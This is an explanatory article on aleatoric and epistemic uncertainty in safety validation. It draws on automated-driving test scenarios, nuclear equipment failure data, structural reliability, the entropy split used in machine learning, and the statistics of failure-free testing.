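# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in safety validation with limited data

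## What are the two kinds of uncertainty in a safety test?

Safety validation means gathering evidence that a system, such as a bridge, a reactor's cooling pump or a self-driving car, will fail rarely enough in use for people to accept the risk. Much of the evidence comes from a limited number of tests, so some uncertainty always remains. Engineers sort it into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation that the chosen model treats as chance, such as different results from two runs of the same test. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, which more data or a better model could reduce. Engineering texts often write "aleatory" for "aleatoric".

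Automated driving has made the subject urgent for regulators. In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show through simulation, track testing and real-world trials that their system poses no unreasonable risk, and the system must drive at least as well as a competent human. To show this, a manufacturer needs a measure of failure and a way to describe the situations where it might occur.

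### Measuring failure

What counts as a failure depends on the question. For a car, it might be a crash, a near miss or a moment when a human had to take over. The failure probability is the chance of failure per trial, where a trial can be a mile, a trip, a scenario or a "demand" (an occasion on which a system has to act). The failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of time or distance. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, warn against using the two interchangeably. A probability lies between 0 and 1, while a rate has no upper limit. They also need different statistical models, because a probability describes a series of separate trials and a rate describes events scattered along a continuous stretch of time or road.

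Nuclear plants record some equipment failures per demand and others per hour of operation. *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a lecture from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reports 214 failures in 75,452 demands for emergency diesel generators across the industry, a failure probability of about 0.28 per cent. Service water pumps, which run for long periods, had 2 failures in about 16.3 million hours, or roughly one per eight million hours.

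### Describing the situation

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van in front of an automated car. This is a scenario, a description of events that the system must handle. Experts can discuss the hazard from this description alone, but they cannot run it as a test because it does not specify the car's speed or the pedestrian's distance from the car.

Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, proposed three levels of detail that the field still uses. A functional scenario is a description in ordinary language, like the sentence about the van. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each a range. A concrete scenario fixes one value for every parameter. For the van, with illustrative numbers, the last two levels might look like this:

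| Parameter | Logical scenario | One concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Car speed | 20–50 km/h | 40 km/h |
| Distance to the pedestrian at the moment of stepping out | 5–40 m | 18 m |
| Walking speed | 0.5–2.5 m/s | 1.4 m/s |
| Light on the road | 1–10,000 lux | 10 lux |

Menzel and colleagues give the example of a car that follows a truck round a motorway bend. Lane width, curve radius and the two vehicles' positions become parameters, and "follows" becomes the condition that the truck's position along the lane is greater than the car's. They deliberately kept the list short and note that a fuller description of the truck alone would add its dimensions, weight and engine power. A logical scenario can also include a probability distribution for each range and correlations between parameters. If the ranges are continuous, any number of concrete scenarios can be drawn from it.

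Some later work adds a fourth level, the abstract scenario, which is a machine-readable version of the functional description. A test case is a concrete scenario together with criteria for passing, a definition that *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) takes from the automotive standard ISO/PAS 21448. In the van example, the criterion might be that the car stops without touching the pedestrian.

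Two more terms describe the world that scenarios come from. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as city streets with a speed limit of 50 km/h, by day and by night, without snow. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the situations the system meets in use. Zhao and colleagues liken the design domain to an operational profile without the probabilities.

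A failure probability depends on both the system and the profile of conditions it encounters. Suppose the car hits the pedestrian in 1 of every 1,000 van encounters in daylight and in 1 of every 50 at night. If a tenth of the encounters happen at night, the overall failure probability is 0.29 per cent. If four tenths do, it is 0.86 per cent, even though the car and its software are the same.

### The next run and the unknown probability

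When testers run the concrete scenario from the table many times with a dummy on a test track, the four parameters stay fixed, but tyre grip, brake temperature, camera noise and the exact moment the software processes an image vary slightly from run to run. The car may stop short in one run and hit the dummy in the next. On public roads the parameters themselves also vary, which adds to the spread of outcomes.

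Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty that would remain even if the testers knew the exact failure probability. If they knew it was 1 in 100, they still could not tell whether the next run would end in a collision. More runs would not help, because the chance would stay at 1 in 100.

In practice, the testers don't know the car's failure probability. Suppose they have done 20 runs without a collision. A car with a failure probability of 1 in 100 per run would produce this record 82 per cent of the time, but a car with a failure probability of 1 in 10 would still produce it 12 per cent of the time. The record favours the better car without ruling out the worse one. This remaining doubt about the failure probability is epistemic uncertainty, and more runs would reduce it.

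Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2021), in *Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning*, illustrate the contrast with two examples. Before a coin toss, even the best model can give only the probabilities of heads and tails. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can learn from a dictionary that it means head.

The mathematics has two levels to match. Let $p$ be the failure probability, $n$ the number of runs and $k$ the number of failures among them. If the runs are independent and $p$ stays constant, the chance of exactly $k$ failures is

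$$P(k \mid p) = \binom{n}{k}\, p^{k} (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

The vertical bar means "given", and the bracketed term counts the ways in which $k$ failures can fall among $n$ runs. This level describes only how outcomes vary once $p$ has a value. The other level is a distribution $\pi(p)$, which expresses how plausible each value of $p$ is in the light of present knowledge. To predict the number of failures without knowing $p$, one averages the formula over that distribution:

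$$P(k) = \int_0^1 \binom{n}{k}\, p^{k} (1-p)^{n-k}\, \pi(p)\, dp.$$

The NRC lecture derives the same pair of formulas for a coin that may not be fair. Nuclear risk analysts call this the "probability of frequency" approach, in which a frequency describes the chance process and a probability describes the analyst's belief about that frequency.

The distribution $\pi(p)$ before the test is the prior, and the distribution after it is the posterior. Bayes' theorem updates the prior by giving more weight to the values of $p$ that made the observed results likely. In a simplified example, the car is either good, with $p$ = 1 in 100, or bad, with $p$ = 1 in 10, and the testers initially think both equally plausible. Their chance of a collision in the first run is then 5.5 per cent, the average of the two. After 20 runs without a collision, the posterior probability that the car is good is 87 per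 cent, and the chance of a collision in the next run falls to 2.2 per cent. If the car really is good, further testing will bring that figure down towards 1 per cent, but not below it.

Whether the 5.5 per cent is a known frequency or an even split between a good car and a bad one makes no difference for the first run alone, but it makes a large difference for a fleet. Over 10,000 such encounters, a known probability of 5.5 per cent means about 550 collisions, give or take a few dozen. The even split means about 100 or about 1,000, and hardly ever a number near 550. Chance variation largely averages out over many encounters, but ignorance about $p$ does not, because the same $p$ applies to every encounter. A single overall figure can therefore hide the outcome that a regulator would most want to know about.

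Analysts who do not want to state a prior usually use a confidence bound instead. The tester calculates a 95 per cent upper confidence bound from the results, using a rule chosen so that, if the whole test programme were repeated many times, the bound would be at or above the true failure probability at least 95 per cent of the time. This guarantee describes how the rule performs over many repetitions. Saying that the true value has a 95 per cent chance of lying below one particular bound is a statement about belief, which requires a prior.

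An upper bound on a failure rate takes into account how many trials were run, which a percentage alone does not. In the NRC's data, explosive valves, which a small charge forces open, failed in 3 of 713 trials, or 0.42 per cent, fairly close to the diesel generators' 0.28 per cent. A standard binomial calculation puts the upper bound at about 1.1 per cent for the valves, more than twice the observed share, and at about 0.32 per cent for the generators. The generators have had a hundred times as many trials, which leaves much less uncertainty about their true failure rate.

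### The form used in structural engineering

Engineers who design bridges and foundations can rarely count failures, since they cannot build a thousand copies and wait for some to collapse. They calculate the failure probability from the quantities that cause failure. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, start from the standard expression

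$$P_f = \int_{g(x)\le 0} f_X(x)\, dx.$$

Here $x$ is a list of the quantities that vary, such as the strength of a beam and the load on it. The function $f_X(x)$ is their joint probability density, which gives the relative frequency of each combination. The performance function $g(x)$ is positive when the structure survives and negative when it fails, with zero as the boundary. The integral adds up the density over all the combinations that lead to failure, which gives the failure probability $P_f$. In the van scenario, $x$ would hold the car's speed, the distance, the walking speed, the light and the road's grip, and $g$ could be the distance available minus the car's stopping distance.

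The expression assumes that the engineer knows $f_X$ exactly, which almost never happens. Li and colleagues therefore let the density depend on parameters $\theta$, such as the mean and spread of the load, so that the failure probability becomes a function of them:

$$P_f(\theta) = \int_{g(x)\le 0} f_X(x \mid \theta)\, dx.$$

The integral that defines $P_f(\theta)$ accounts for chance variation. The engineer's ignorance is about the value of $\theta$, and if the engineer describes it with a distribution $f_\Theta(\theta)$, the average failure probability is $\int P_f(\theta)\, f_\Theta(\theta)\, d\theta$. This is the same two-level model as in the car test, except that the engineer uses a calculation from physics instead of a count of collisions.

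An example in the same paper shows how much the second level can matter. A structure's strength has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and its load has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4, both normally distributed. If these four numbers are exact, the failure probability is 0.27 per cent. Li and colleagues then treat each number as uncertain, with a standard deviation of a fifth of its value. The average failure probability rises to 2.2 per cent, about eight times as much, because unfavourable parameters raise the risk far more than favourable ones lower it. The central 95 per cent of the possible failure probabilities run from about 2 in 100 million to 16 per cent.

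Li and colleagues then add five measurements each of strength and load and compute the posterior. The 95 per cent range runs from 0.37 to 24 per cent. They describe the intervals as narrower, which is true relative to the size of the risk, because the upper end was millions of times the lower end before the update and is about 60 times the lower end after it. In absolute terms the range grew wider and its upper end rose, because the five strengths average 43.6, against a prior expectation of 50, and the five loads average 31, against a prior expectation of 20. New data usually reduce ignorance, but they can also show that the system is worse than its designers thought.

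### What the ignorance can be about

So far the unknown has been a number, either $p$ or $\theta$. NRC guidance on risk assessment calls this parameter uncertainty and lists two other types of epistemic uncertainty. Model uncertainty concerns the form of the calculation. A simulator may treat wet asphalt as uniformly slippery, or a formula may assume that the runs are independent when they all use the same misaligned camera. Completeness uncertainty concerns what the analysis leaves out. A test plan for the van scenario might not include a child on a scooter or a second pedestrian who follows the first. More runs of the planned tests would narrow the parameter uncertainty but would not reduce the uncertainty from these omissions.

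### Where the terms come from

The vocabulary developed in the analysis of rare and costly disasters. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a US repository for nuclear waste, had to satisfy rules that cover 10,000 years, and its 1996 risk assessment separated the two kinds of uncertainty throughout. Helton, Martell and Tierney (2000), in *Characterization of subjective uncertainty in the 1996 performance assessment*, explain that the stochastic uncertainty came from disruptions that might occur over that period, and the subjective uncertainty arose because the analysts could not settle on single values for many of the inputs. Earthquake specialists included the same separation in their guidance on seismic hazard. A National Academies panel that reviewed this guidance cautioned that a rigorous separation takes far more effort and expertise than are available for most hazard studies.

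Machine learning adopted the terms later. Hüllermeier and Waegeman cite Hora (1996) and Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) for the distinction itself. They also name Senge and colleagues (2014), who applied it to medical decisions, and Kendall and Gal (2017), who brought it to deep learning. In machine learning the terms usually describe uncertainty about a single prediction, such as whether the shape beside the van is a person, while in safety validation they describe what the testers know about the whole car. A vision system's confidence estimates can be accurate while the testers remain very unsure how often the car will hit someone.

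Both fields inherited a dispute over how to distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, because the classification can depend on the modeller. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) classifies an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it and aleatory if not.

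## Is the distinction a fact about the world or a choice of model?

Under this rule, an uncertainty can change class while the world stays the same. Suppose an automated car brakes from 40 km/h in the van scenario, and its stopping distance varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 metre (the numbers are illustrative). If the testers' model leaves out the cause of this variation, all of it is aleatoric. The testers then find that much of it comes from the road's grip, and they add grip to the model as a quantity they could measure but have not yet measured. The variances of independent causes add, so the total variance of 1 square metre might divide into 0.64 from grip and 0.36 from everything else. The part from grip is now epistemic, because measuring friction before each run would remove it. The remaining standard deviation would then be 0.6 metres.

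The testers could also measure brake temperature and tyre wear. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) illustrates the extreme case with a die. All the uncertainty is aleatoric for someone who measures nothing about the throw, but no aleatoric uncertainty would remain for someone who could measure every relevant physical quantity, because the throw would then be deterministic.

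Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen defend the classification as useful because it shows which uncertainties the modeller might still reduce. The classification also depends on the modeller's plans. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 article from the machine learning conference ICLR, recounts their argument that an uncertainty may count as epistemic until the modeller decides to stop gathering information, and as aleatoric after that. If the modeller later thinks of another measurement, the uncertainty becomes epistemic again.

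In earthquake engineering, the choice of model can affect what gets built. An analyst who knows little about the faults under a site in the eastern United States can assume that earthquakes strike at random across the region at a constant average rate, which makes most of the uncertainty aleatoric. Another analyst can model individual faults without knowing how many there are, where they lie or how much stress they carry. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, which reviews guidance on seismic hazard, points out that both models give about the same mean hazard because the second analyst knows no more than the first. But the fault model has far more epistemic uncertainty.

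Seismic analysts display epistemic uncertainty as a family of hazard curves, each giving the chance of exceeding any given strength of shaking. Switching from one model to the other leaves the mean curve almost unchanged but moves the median and the other percentiles, so a design based on the median depends on a modelling choice unrelated to the ground. The division is "somewhat arbitrary", according to the guidance. The panel concluded that the classification is ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty is fundamentally epistemic.

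### Variability as a property of the system

Many engineers define aleatoric uncertainty without mentioning a modeller. According to *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026), intrinsic randomness would make outcomes unpredictable even under perfect knowledge. More data can improve the estimated distribution but can't reduce the variability. Li and colleagues likewise describe aleatoric uncertainty as a property of the structure and epistemic uncertainty as a property of the observer. In their example, the wind on a building is random, while the engineer's statistics about the wind come from limited records and would improve with longer ones.

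*Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) applies the same distinction to a levee. Uncertainty about the highest future water level is aleatoric, while uncertainty about the levee's capacity to withstand a given level is epistemic, because the capacity is not random even though nobody knows it exactly.

This view has much in its favour. How often a river floods does not depend on what an engineer assumes, and an engineer who assumes too narrow a range of water levels is wrong about the river. But it is hard to say how much "perfect knowledge" should include. Complete knowledge of the atmosphere and the catchment would make next month's water level much less uncertain. Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson (2012), in *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications*, remark that outside quantum physics, uncertainty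 is irreducible more for practical reasons than in principle.

The two views conflict less once the model is stated. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* defines aleatoric uncertainty as $\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x)$, the variance of the outcome $Y$ when the recorded variables $x$ are fixed. The modeller chooses which variables to record, but after that choice, and for a given mix of conditions, the variance is a fact that testers can estimate well or badly. In the braking example, the correct standard deviation is 1 metre for a model that omits grip and 0.6 metres for one that includes it. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) similarly argues that the distinction is unambiguous only within a particular model.

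### Why shared ignorance matters for a fleet

Even if the label depends on the model, it has practical consequences for repeated use. As the example of the good and bad cars showed, ignorance about $p$ does not average out over a fleet. We can calculate the size of the effect by comparing a car with a known failure probability of 0.01 per trip with a car whose failure probability is either 0 or 0.02, with equal probability. Both have a 0.01 chance of failing on the next trip.

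Over 100 trips the two cases separate. Let $K$ be the number of failures in $n$ trips, and assume that trips are independent once $p$ is fixed. The law of total variance divides the variance of $K$ into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(K) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(K \mid p)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[K \mid p]\big) = n\,\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)] + n^2\,\mathrm{Var}(p).$$

The first part is the chance variation that remains for a given $p$, averaged over the possible values of $p$. The second part comes from not knowing $p$. If $p$ is known to be 0.01, the second part is zero and the variance is 100 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.99. If $p$ is equally likely to be 0 or 0.02, the first part is 100 × ½ × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.98. The variance of $p$ is 0.01² = 0.0001, so the second part is 100² × 0.0001 = 1, and the total is 1.98. The expected number of failures is 1 in both cases, but the chance of five or more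 is about 0.003 in the first case and about 0.025 in the second.

If $p$ were chosen independently before each trip, with equal probability of being 0 or 0.02, the extra variance would disappear and the result would be the same as for a known $p$ of 0.01. An intermediate case is a fleet of ten cars that make ten trips each, where each car independently has a 50% chance of a manufacturing defect that raises $p$ from 0 to 0.02.

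| Failure probability per trip | Variance of failures in 100 trips | Chance of no failures | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.003 |
| 0 or 0.02, decided afresh for each trip | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.003 |
| 0 or 0.02, decided once for each of ten cars | 1.08 | 0.38 | 0.005 |
| 0 or 0.02, the same for all 100 trips | 1.98 | 0.57 | 0.025 |

Software faults belong in the last row, because every car runs the same program. Sharing faults makes both a clean record and a bad one more likely than if each car's faults were independent.

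The gap widens as the fleet grows, since the first part of the variance increases with $n$ and the second with $n^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the observed failure share, $K/n$. The part due to chance shrinks towards zero as trips accumulate, while the part due to ignorance stays at $\mathrm{Var}(p)$. If $p$ is known to be 0.01, the probability of at least one failure is 63 per cent over 100 trips and nearly 100 per cent over 1,000. With the even split, it is 43 per cent over 100 trips and never passes 50 per cent, because there is a 50 per cent probability that the car cannot fail. Scaling up a per-trip risk as if each trip were a new draw therefore overstates the probability of at least one failure and understates the probability of many failures.

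Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen stress this effect, which they describe as statistical dependence between random events. In the fleet example, the dependence is hard to see from any two trips because the correlation between their outcomes is only about 0.01. But 100 trips form 4,950 pairs, and their combined correlations double the variance of the total. An analyst who classifies the uncertainty about $p$ as chance and then treats trips as independent will underestimate that variance by half.

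The National Academies panel uses a coin to argue that the label should not affect a decision. A rational person should accept the same bet before the toss, when the uncertainty is aleatoric, as after the coin has landed unseen, when it is epistemic. The argument holds for one bet. A hundred bets on a hundred tosses will win roughly half the time, whereas a hundred identical bets on one covered coin will all win or all lose.

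A second difference is that people can learn about an unknown probability and act on what they learn. In the even split, the first failure proves that $p$ is 0.02, and the operator can withdraw the fleet. At a known 0.01, a failure gives no new information about $p$. Similarly, the panel says that a building's owner should decide on the estimated mean hazard alone if that estimate will stay the same over the project's life. If new research may change the estimate, the owner should allow for that, because strengthening a finished building is expensive and a later fall in the estimated hazard brings only a modest saving.

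### What happens when analysts change the labels

In a draft report for a US Department of Energy programme on extending the life of nuclear plants, Unwin and colleagues tested how much the labels matter. They used a model of a weld between two different metals in a reactor's cooling system, where stress and hot water can slowly cause cracks. The model calculates when a crack starts, how deep it is after 60 years, and the pressure at which the weld would then burst. It has about a dozen inputs, including the metal's strength and the stress that welding left in it.

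They ran the model under eight labellings. One treated all the main inputs as aleatoric, another treated them all as epistemic, and five treated only some as epistemic, such as the residual stress alone. Each input kept the same probability distribution across these seven cases, so only the label changed. In the eighth, residual stress and metal strength varied by chance, but the parameters of their distributions were also uncertain.

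Each calculation used two nested loops. The outer loop drew a value for every epistemic input. The inner loop held those values fixed and drew the aleatoric inputs 3,000 times. The outer loop ran 3,000 times, so each labelling produced nine million burst pressures.

When Unwin and colleagues pooled all nine million results, it made practically no difference which uncertainties were labelled aleatoric and which epistemic. In about 17 per cent of the simulations, the crack went through the wall, which the model counts as a burst pressure of zero. Pooling gives the answer for one weld, as it does for a single trip of the car.

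They then tried a more cautious rule. For each round of the outer loop they averaged the burst pressures from the inner loop, then took the level that 95 per cent of these averages exceeded. This level varied by more than 30 megapascals between labellings, about twice the modelled plant's operating pressure. Averaging removes only the spread from inputs in the inner loop, so moving an influential input to the outer loop spreads out the averages and changes the level, even though nobody has learned anything new about the weld.

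Unwin and colleagues had hoped that a rule based on the 5th percentile in both loops might be stable, but the many zeros made it hard to compare. The 25th percentile in both loops varied less than the averages did, but still too much for them to call it robust.

The decision rules were hypothetical and the weld model was simplified. The researchers had no published spread for several inputs, so they assumed 10 per cent either side of the nominal value. The experiment therefore shows that relabelling can change a cautious decision, but not how often it does so in practice. Unwin and colleagues concluded that analysts who keep the distinction need a more consistent and defensible basis for it.

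One such basis, which the fleet calculation suggests, is whether a quantity has the same value in all the units that a decision covers. For a decision about a hundred welds, residual stress belongs in the inner loop if it differs independently from weld to weld, and in the outer loop if one welding procedure left an unknown but similar stress in all of them. Structural engineers can keep the two levels separate with tools such as probability boxes, which bound an unknown distribution from above and below, and hierarchical models, which put a distribution on its parameters.

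### The entropy split in machine learning

Machine learning researchers want software to calculate both kinds of uncertainty for each input. A car could then distinguish a blurred image, which might be a person or a post, from a clear image of something absent from its training data. The usual method measures uncertainty as entropy, written $H$. For two possible outcomes, entropy is 0 bits if one outcome is certain and 1 bit if both are equally likely.

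Let $x$ be the image, $y$ the correct label and $\theta$ the parameters of the network. After training, many values of $\theta$ remain plausible, and $\mathbb{E}_\theta$ denotes an average over them. The entropy of the averaged prediction then splits into two terms:

$$\underbrace{H\big[\mathbb{E}_\theta\, p(y \mid x,\theta)\big]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\, H\big[p(y \mid x,\theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta \mid x)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

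The aleatoric term is the average entropy of the individual predictions. The epistemic term is the mutual information between label and parameters, which measures how much knowing the right $\theta$ would reduce the uncertainty about $y$. Suppose ten plausible versions of a network classify a shape beside the van. If all ten give a 50 per cent chance that it is a person, the total uncertainty is 1 bit and all of it is aleatoric. If five give 100 per cent and five give 0 per cent, the total is again 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic.

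The epistemic share of the uncertainty can be small for each trip even when uncertainty about the fleet is large. If the car's $p$ is equally likely to be 0 or 0.02, the formula gives a total uncertainty of 0.081 bits for the next trip, of which 0.010 bits, or an eighth, is epistemic. Uncertainty about $p$ accounts for half of the variance over 100 trips and about 99 per cent over 10,000.

Researchers also disagree about what the terms mean. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* lists nine schools of thought and shows that some contradict each other. In one example, a learner estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and after training only two values remain plausible, 0 and 1. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between plausible models, because the two models disagree completely. Wimmer and colleagues instead define it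 by axioms under which it falls as the set of plausible models shrinks, so for them it is close to zero here and would be greatest if every value between 0 and 1 were equally plausible. The entropy formula gives 1 bit for the two-value case and 0.28 bits for the even spread, so the two definitions rank the cases in opposite orders. A third school measures epistemic uncertainty by how far an input lies from the training data, and the example does not give enough information to calculate that.

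Definitions of aleatoric uncertainty also conflict. Suppose someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve. Even with unlimited data, the line will be wrong in places, an error known as model bias. Some researchers count this bias as aleatoric because no amount of data will remove it while the model remains a line. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* contrasts this view with Hüllermeier and Waegeman's point that a richer type of model could remove the error, which would make it epistemic. This is the same dispute as the one about road grip, except that it concerns the type of model instead of the list of variables.

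The estimates are also hard to separate in practice. The ICLR article reports that Mucsányi and colleagues compared the two terms of the split across twelve methods and found rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so inputs with a high aleatoric score nearly always had a high epistemic score. The aleatoric scores detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as the epistemic scores, which researchers usually recommend for that task. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford-Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) attribute the confusion to the vocabulary, since two categories cannot express all the distinct quantities researchers care about.

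### What common estimators miss

A clearer definition would still leave the problem of estimation. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty*, start from the standard breakdown of a prediction's expected squared error. If $\hat{y}$ is the prediction, then for each input $x$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat{y})^2\big] = \sigma^2(x) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat{y}) + \mathrm{bias}^2(\hat{y}).$$

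The term $\sigma^2(x)$ is the noise in the data, which is aleatoric. The variance is how much the prediction would change if one retrained the model on a new sample of data or from a new random starting point. The bias is the gap between the average prediction over all such retrainings and the true mean. Jiménez and colleagues count both variance and bias as epistemic. Common estimators measure how much plausible versions of a model differ from one another, so they miss any error that all the versions share, which one can measure only by knowing the true mean.

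Deep ensembles, a popular method, miss even more of the epistemic uncertainty. The developer trains several networks on the same data from different random starting points and uses the disagreement between their average predictions as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. Jiménez and colleagues show mathematically that this disagreement captures only the effect of the random training procedure, and leaves out both the bias and the uncertainty from having one particular data set.

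The researchers tested eight methods on artificial data, for which they knew the true answer. The true curve oscillated rapidly at the left of the range, where there were few data points, and was smooth at the right, where there were many points and more noise. A good method would report high epistemic uncertainty on the left and high aleatoric uncertainty on the right. To measure the variance and bias directly, they also drew 20 new data sets and trained ten networks on each.

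On the left, the deep ensembles fit a smooth curve through the oscillations and attributed the remaining error to noise in the data. As the training set grew from 50 to 500 points, their estimate of epistemic uncertainty fell even though their predictions were still wrong. With 100 points, deep evidential regression, which trains one network to output its own uncertainty, had the lowest epistemic estimate of the eight methods and the largest bias.

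Two methods, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the Laplace approximation, gave much higher epistemic estimates than the others. Both approximate a Bayesian posterior over the network's parameters. Jiménez and colleagues consider these higher estimates more careful and realistic. But the estimates did not track the bias, which was about as large as for the other methods. With 100 points, the noise estimates from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo were also further from the truth than those of any other method.

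The experiments used one curve with a single input variable, and a modern vision system may have much less bias on ordinary images. The experiments show that estimators can fail this way, but not how often they do on the road. The mathematical point does not depend on the curve, because any method that measures only disagreement between versions of the model will miss an error they all share.

### A model's own score as safety evidence

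A low epistemic uncertainty score from a car's vision system is weak evidence that the system is safe. The score may be low because the network has learned the task, or because every plausible version of the network makes the same mistake.

An uncertainty score can still be useful as part of the system under test. Suppose the car slows down whenever its score passes a threshold. Testers can run the car with this rule in place, count collisions, including those that happen while the score is low, and estimate the whole car's failure probability in the usual way. The trials need to resemble the car's intended use, since a score that works on familiar streets may not work elsewhere. The choice of score should also depend on the task. According to the ICLR article, Mucsányi and colleagues found that the best method for detecting wrong answers was not the best for deciding when to withhold an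 answer.

Mistaking bias for noise is particularly dangerous when a safety argument relies on repetition. Suppose a car's detection network misses a pedestrian in one image out of ten, and the car brakes if the network detects the person in any of three successive images. If the misses come from independent noise, the network misses all three times in 1 encounter out of 1,000. If they occur only because the network never detects people in a certain type of dark coat, and a tenth of pedestrians wear one, it misses all three times in 1 encounter out of 10. The average miss rate per image is the same in both cases. In the second case, every car with that network would also fail to detect the same pedestrians.

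## How much can a finite number of tests show?

Counting failures does not depend on the car's estimate of its own uncertainty. The best possible result is zero failures, which is also the easiest to analyse.

### A run of tests without a failure

Suppose a car fails each trial with probability $p$, and the trials are independent. It gets through one trial with probability $1-p$ and through $n$ trials with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper confidence bound, $p_U$, is the failure probability at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

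$$(1-p_U)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

Any car with a higher failure probability would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of producing the record. Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p_U) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which leaves a rule simple enough to use without a calculator:

$$p_U \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 99 per cent confidence the 3 becomes 4.6.

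After 1,000 runs of the pedestrian scenario without a collision, the upper bound on the failure probability is 0.3 per cent. A car that hits one pedestrian in 334 would have a 5 per cent chance of passing such a test. At that rate, a fleet that met 100,000 pedestrians in this way each year would have about 300 collisions. To bring the bound down to 1 in 100,000, the testers would need 300,000 collision-free runs.

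The scope of the bound depends on how the testers chose the runs. If all 1,000 repeat one concrete scenario, with the car at 40 km/h and the pedestrian 18 metres away, the bound applies only to those conditions. If the testers drew the runs from the logical scenario in the proportions found on the road, the bound applies to such encounters in general.

The same arithmetic appears in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics and software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the standard's table of how much failure-free use would qualify existing software for each safety level. At 95 per cent confidence, the highest level requires 300,000 failure-free demands for a system that acts only on demand, which corresponds to a failure probability of at most 1 in 100,000 per demand. For a system that runs continuously, it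 requires 3 billion failure-free hours.

### Distance, and the cost of a failure

Driving does not divide naturally into trials, so the automotive standard ISO 21448 works with a rate per unit of distance. The standard covers hazards from systems that work as designed but respond wrongly to a situation, such as an emergency brake that reacts to a shadow. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) goes through the standard's example of unwarranted braking, where the acceptable rate is based on how often human drivers have rear-end collisions.

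If events occur independently and at a constant rate $A$, their number over a distance $\tau$ follows a Poisson distribution with mean $A\tau$. The chance of no events is then $e^{-A\tau}$. Setting this equal to the significance level $\alpha$, the tolerated chance of passing a system that is only just unacceptable, gives the required distance:

$$\tau = -\frac{\ln \alpha}{A}.$$

With $\alpha$ = 0.05 and an acceptable rate of one event per million kilometres, the car must cover 3 million kilometres without an event. This is the rule of three applied to distance instead of trials.

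Testers can also decide in advance to allow $k$ events. They then need a distance at which a just-unacceptable system would have at most a 5 per cent chance of producing $k$ events or fewer:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \frac{e^{-A\tau}(A\tau)^i}{i!} \le 0.05.$$

For $k$ = 1 the condition becomes $e^{-A\tau}(1+A\tau) \le 0.05$, which requires $A\tau$ = 4.74 instead of 3.00. Allowing one failure therefore adds 58 per cent to the distance. In return, a good system is less likely to fail the test through bad luck:

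| Failures allowed | Distance needed, in multiples of $1/A$ | Chance that a system with half the acceptable rate passes | Chance that a system with a tenth of the acceptable rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.74 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.30 | 39% | 97% |
| 10 | 16.96 | 77% | nearly 100% |

The zero-failure test is the shortest, but it rejects nearly four out of five systems that are twice as safe as they need to be.

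The testers must fix $k$ before they start. If they plan for no failures, see one, and then drive on to 4.74 hoping to avoid a second, a system exactly at the limit has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5 to 7.6 per cent. Betschinske and colleagues therefore rule out extending a failed test of this type. Sequential tests avoid the problem because they allow for repeated looks at the data from the outset.

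### Road deaths

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the zero-failure formula to road deaths in the United States. Human drivers there had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. An automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

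Injuries and crashes are much more common, so testing for them takes less driving. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same calculation gives 3.9 million miles. For reported crashes, at 190 per 100 million miles, it gives 1.6 million.
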